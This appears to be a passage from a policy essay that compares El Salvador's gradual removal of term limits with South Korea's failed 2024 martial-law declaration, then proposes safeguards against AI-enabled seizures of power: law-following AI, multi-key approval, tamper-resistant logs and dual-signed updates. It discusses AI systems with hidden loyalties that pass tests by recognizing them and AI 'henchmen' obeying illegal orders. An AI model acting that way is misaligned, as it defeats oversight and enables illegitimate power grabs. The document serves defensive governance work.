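| 3 September 2021 | The replacement judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term | The ban on consecutive terms |
| 4 February 2024 | Bukele won re-election with about 85 percent of the vote | |
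| April 2024 and January 2025 | Two successive legislatures agreed that one legislature could in future amend the constitution alone, by three quarters | The election between the two votes |
| 31 July 2025 | The assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election and lengthen terms from five years to six | The remaining term limit |

The dismissed judges ruled on the night of 1 May that their removal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court. Friendly judges made the later steps much easier.

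Raising the threshold from two thirds to three quarters did not restrain Bukele. The assembly had shrunk from 84 seats to 60, and his party won 54 of them in 2024. The assembly no longer had to wait for an election between the two votes, so it proposed, passed and ratified the July 2025 amendment in a single day.

Popular resistance stopped many attempts elsewhere, but it never became strong enough to stop Bukele. He had suspended some basic rights and jailed tens of thousands of alleged gang members, and most voters credited him with making the streets safe. He might have found another way to stay in power even if the judges had kept their posts, but they would have delayed him and forced him to break the constitution openly.

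### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His military commander banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law but requires him to lift it if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. Yoon's opponents therefore needed 151 of the 300 members to meet and vote to end martial law before soldiers could stop them.

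Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who oversaw operations for the command that controlled the capital's airspace, held up clearance for the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Legislators used the time to reach the National Assembly building, some by climbing its fence. Soldiers broke in through the windows, and staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he had been ordered to bring the legislators out, and that he had told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the bridge to the Assembly.

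At about 1 a.m. the 190 Assembly members present voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed about three and a half hours later. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court voted 8–0 to remove him from office on 4 April 2025, noting that the Assembly had been able to act because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Forethought likewise thinks that the commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

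In February 2026 a trial court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and his former defence minister to 30 years. The Assembly had already changed the martial law statute in July 2025 to bar soldiers and police from entering its building without the speaker's permission. President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's successor, had campaigned for a constitutional rule under which martial law would lapse within 24 hours unless the Assembly approved it. Such an amendment needs 200 votes in the Assembly and a referendum. Parties opposed to Yoon won 192 seats in 2024, so they would have needed at least eight votes from Yoon's party.

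The rule and the refusals depended on each other. The rule gave legislators their only quick legal way to end martial law, and it gave officers more reason to think the order was wrong. But too few members might have reached the chamber without the delays. Yoon had also planned badly, and he was unpopular. If he had commanded drones that obeyed at once, they could have closed the building before most legislators heard the news.

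### Five strategies of constitutional coup-proofing

Some constitutions contain provisions meant to make such refusals more likely. In *Constitutional Coup-Proofing*, Crouch and Sperfeldt (2025) found that 64 current constitutions have provisions aimed at preventing coups, and they sorted those provisions into five strategies.

| Strategy | How it is supposed to work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denouncing coups in the preamble | Weakens a plotter's claim to legitimacy | Republic of Congo, 1992 |
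| Inviolability clause | Keeps the constitution in force and makes usurpers' acts void | Argentina, 1994 |
| Right or duty to resist | Encourages soldiers, officials and citizens to disobey | Ghana, 1992 |
| Ban on public office | Denies coup leaders a political career | Guatemala, whose ban also covers their relatives |
| Coup crimes | Threatens plotters and helpers with punishment | Uganda, 1995 |

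Each strategy has soft and hard versions. Burkina Faso's constitution allowed only civil disobedience, while Paraguay's permits resistance by any available means. Ghana's constitution says that people who resist a coup commit no offence, cancels any punishment the coup's leaders impose on them, and lets those punished apply for compensation. These guarantees make it less risky to refuse to cooperate with a coup, as long as the coup eventually fails.

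Crouch and Sperfeldt did not measure whether the clauses prevent coups, and they left out self-coups. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Pakistan wrote a treason clause into its 1973 constitution, but generals seized power in 1977 and 1999, and the courts approved both takeovers, which a 2010 amendment now forbids them to do. Ghana has had no coup since the early 1980s, but it also reformed its army. Argentina's last military government fell in 1983, eleven years before the country added its clauses, so the clauses can't explain how its coups ended.

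Comparing countries is especially difficult here because those that adopt such clauses have often just had a coup and face a high risk of another. The clauses could therefore look useless, or even harmful, when they are helping. In *Militant Constitutionalism* (2023), the economists Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt asked a similar question about provisions based on militant democracy. Many countries adopted these provisions after a dictatorship, so comparing those countries with others raises the same problem.

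Most of the five strategies try to influence people who might help a plotter or stop him. An AI system has no career to lose and can't be jailed. Criminal penalties can still deter the person giving the orders, but if AI carries out those orders, he needs fewer helpers whom the same penalties might scare off.

### Building the limits into AI systems

A clause that relies on people to refuse, delay or report needs a counterpart in any AI system that takes over their work. Researchers have proposed four such counterparts, but nobody has yet tested them against a real attempt to seize power.

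Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when users order them. They warned that the alternative is "AI henchmen" that are loyal to one person and undeterred by the law. Forethought supports the idea but lists open questions, such as which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal.

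El Salvador is a harder case, because from September 2021 an AI system that accepted the constitutional judges' rulings would have treated Bukele's re-election as lawful. A system that followed its own reading of the constitution instead might have refused to help him, but it would have had a power that no voter had given it. A short list of prohibited acts is safer than asking AI to interpret the whole constitution. For example, no system should use force to stop elected legislators from meeting, whatever a president or court says. Such a list would have covered Yoon's order but not Bukele's gradual changes.

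Requiring several people to approve an operation would reproduce some of the resistance that Yoon encountered. Suppose a drone fleet starts only if three of five key-holders agree, and each has a 30 percent chance of going along with an illegal order. If they decide independently, a plotter gets three approvals about 16 percent of the time. Requiring four approvals cuts this to 3 percent. But in a real attack, if each key-holder can be reached 90 percent of the time, requiring four approvals would block a justified response in about 8 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent when three are required.

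The calculation no longer holds if the president chooses all five key-holders, because they might then behave almost like one person. The plotter's chance could be close to 30 percent or much higher. The US Supreme Court has made this problem worse. Aziz Huq, a constitutional scholar at the University of Chicago, told Gultasli in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding* that the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove almost any official in the executive branch. Some of the key-holders would therefore have to come from Congress, the courts or the states. The court might reject that too, since in 1983 it struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress veto executive decisions.

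Logs of government AI use could expose some plots that officials would have reported. Forethought wants comprehensive records of how the US government uses AI, with software that automatically alerts a court or a congressional committee to suspicious behaviour. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so a company may be unable to see how an agency uses its model. Logs are little use if the president can delete or classify them, so the system should send copies to another branch as it runs and raise an alarm if there is a gap in the record. The copies would be useful to foreign spies, and the alerts would help only if someone read them in time.

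Buying from several suppliers gives less protection against one company's hidden loyalties than it seems to. If four companies each supply a quarter of the drones and one of them is compromised, the plotter has a quarter of the fleet, which may be enough for a coup. The other three quarters help only if someone outside the plot can order them to intervene. If all four companies build on the same model, one act of tampering could affect them all.

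### Who controls the updates

Whoever can update the software can remove all of these protections without changing the constitution or any statute. A president might order a new version that no longer refuses. Even the technically enforced terms of service that Forethought recommends work only while no single person controls the next version.

The systems should therefore reject any update unless the supplier and an office outside the executive have both signed it. Before signing, that office could test the new version with a fixed set of illegal orders and some the developer has never seen. Passing wouldn't prove that the system has no hidden loyalty, because it may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Soldiers also can't wait weeks for an urgent security fix while an enemy exploits the flaw, so the systems could accept a fix with one signature that expires after a few days. The US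 order against company off-switches would make the supplier's signature difficult to arrange, because withholding it could eventually disable a system.

Courts are too slow to supervise each operation after it has begun. The Korean Assembly voted against martial law in two and a half hours, but the Constitutional Court took almost four months to remove Yoon. Forethought asks how judicial review could work at machine speed and concedes that it has no great answer. Judges could use AI to read logs and draft urgent orders, but the AI they use shouldn't come from the supplier whose work they are reviewing.

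A better approach is for courts to do most of their work before a system enters service, by reviewing the list of prohibited acts. As under the sample clause, the system would stay off without the required approvals. Any delay would then hold up someone plotting to seize power instead of the court. It would also hold up a legitimate commander, so the list should cover the use of force inside the country and leave battles abroad to other rules.

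Even imperfect measures may prevent some attempts, because leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, as Forethought notes. None of the four measures would stop someone who secretly built his own weapons without them.

### A checklist for a proposed lock

1. Who can repeal it? Count the seats after the most lopsided recent election, and check whether the same majority could first change the amendment rule, as El Salvador's did.
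2. Who can reinterpret it? Find out who appoints and dismisses the judges, and how many of them one government could replace in a single term.
3. Who can ignore it? List the people and systems that would carry out a forbidden order, and what would make each of them refuse. For an AI system, include everyone who can change its software.
4. Who can outrun it? Compare how long a seizure of power would take with how long the court or parliament needs to respond. If the seizure is faster, the systems should stay off until someone approves their use.
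5. Who would notice? Name at least one person outside the leader's control who would see a breach within hours, and check that this person has the access, the legal right and the protection needed to report it.
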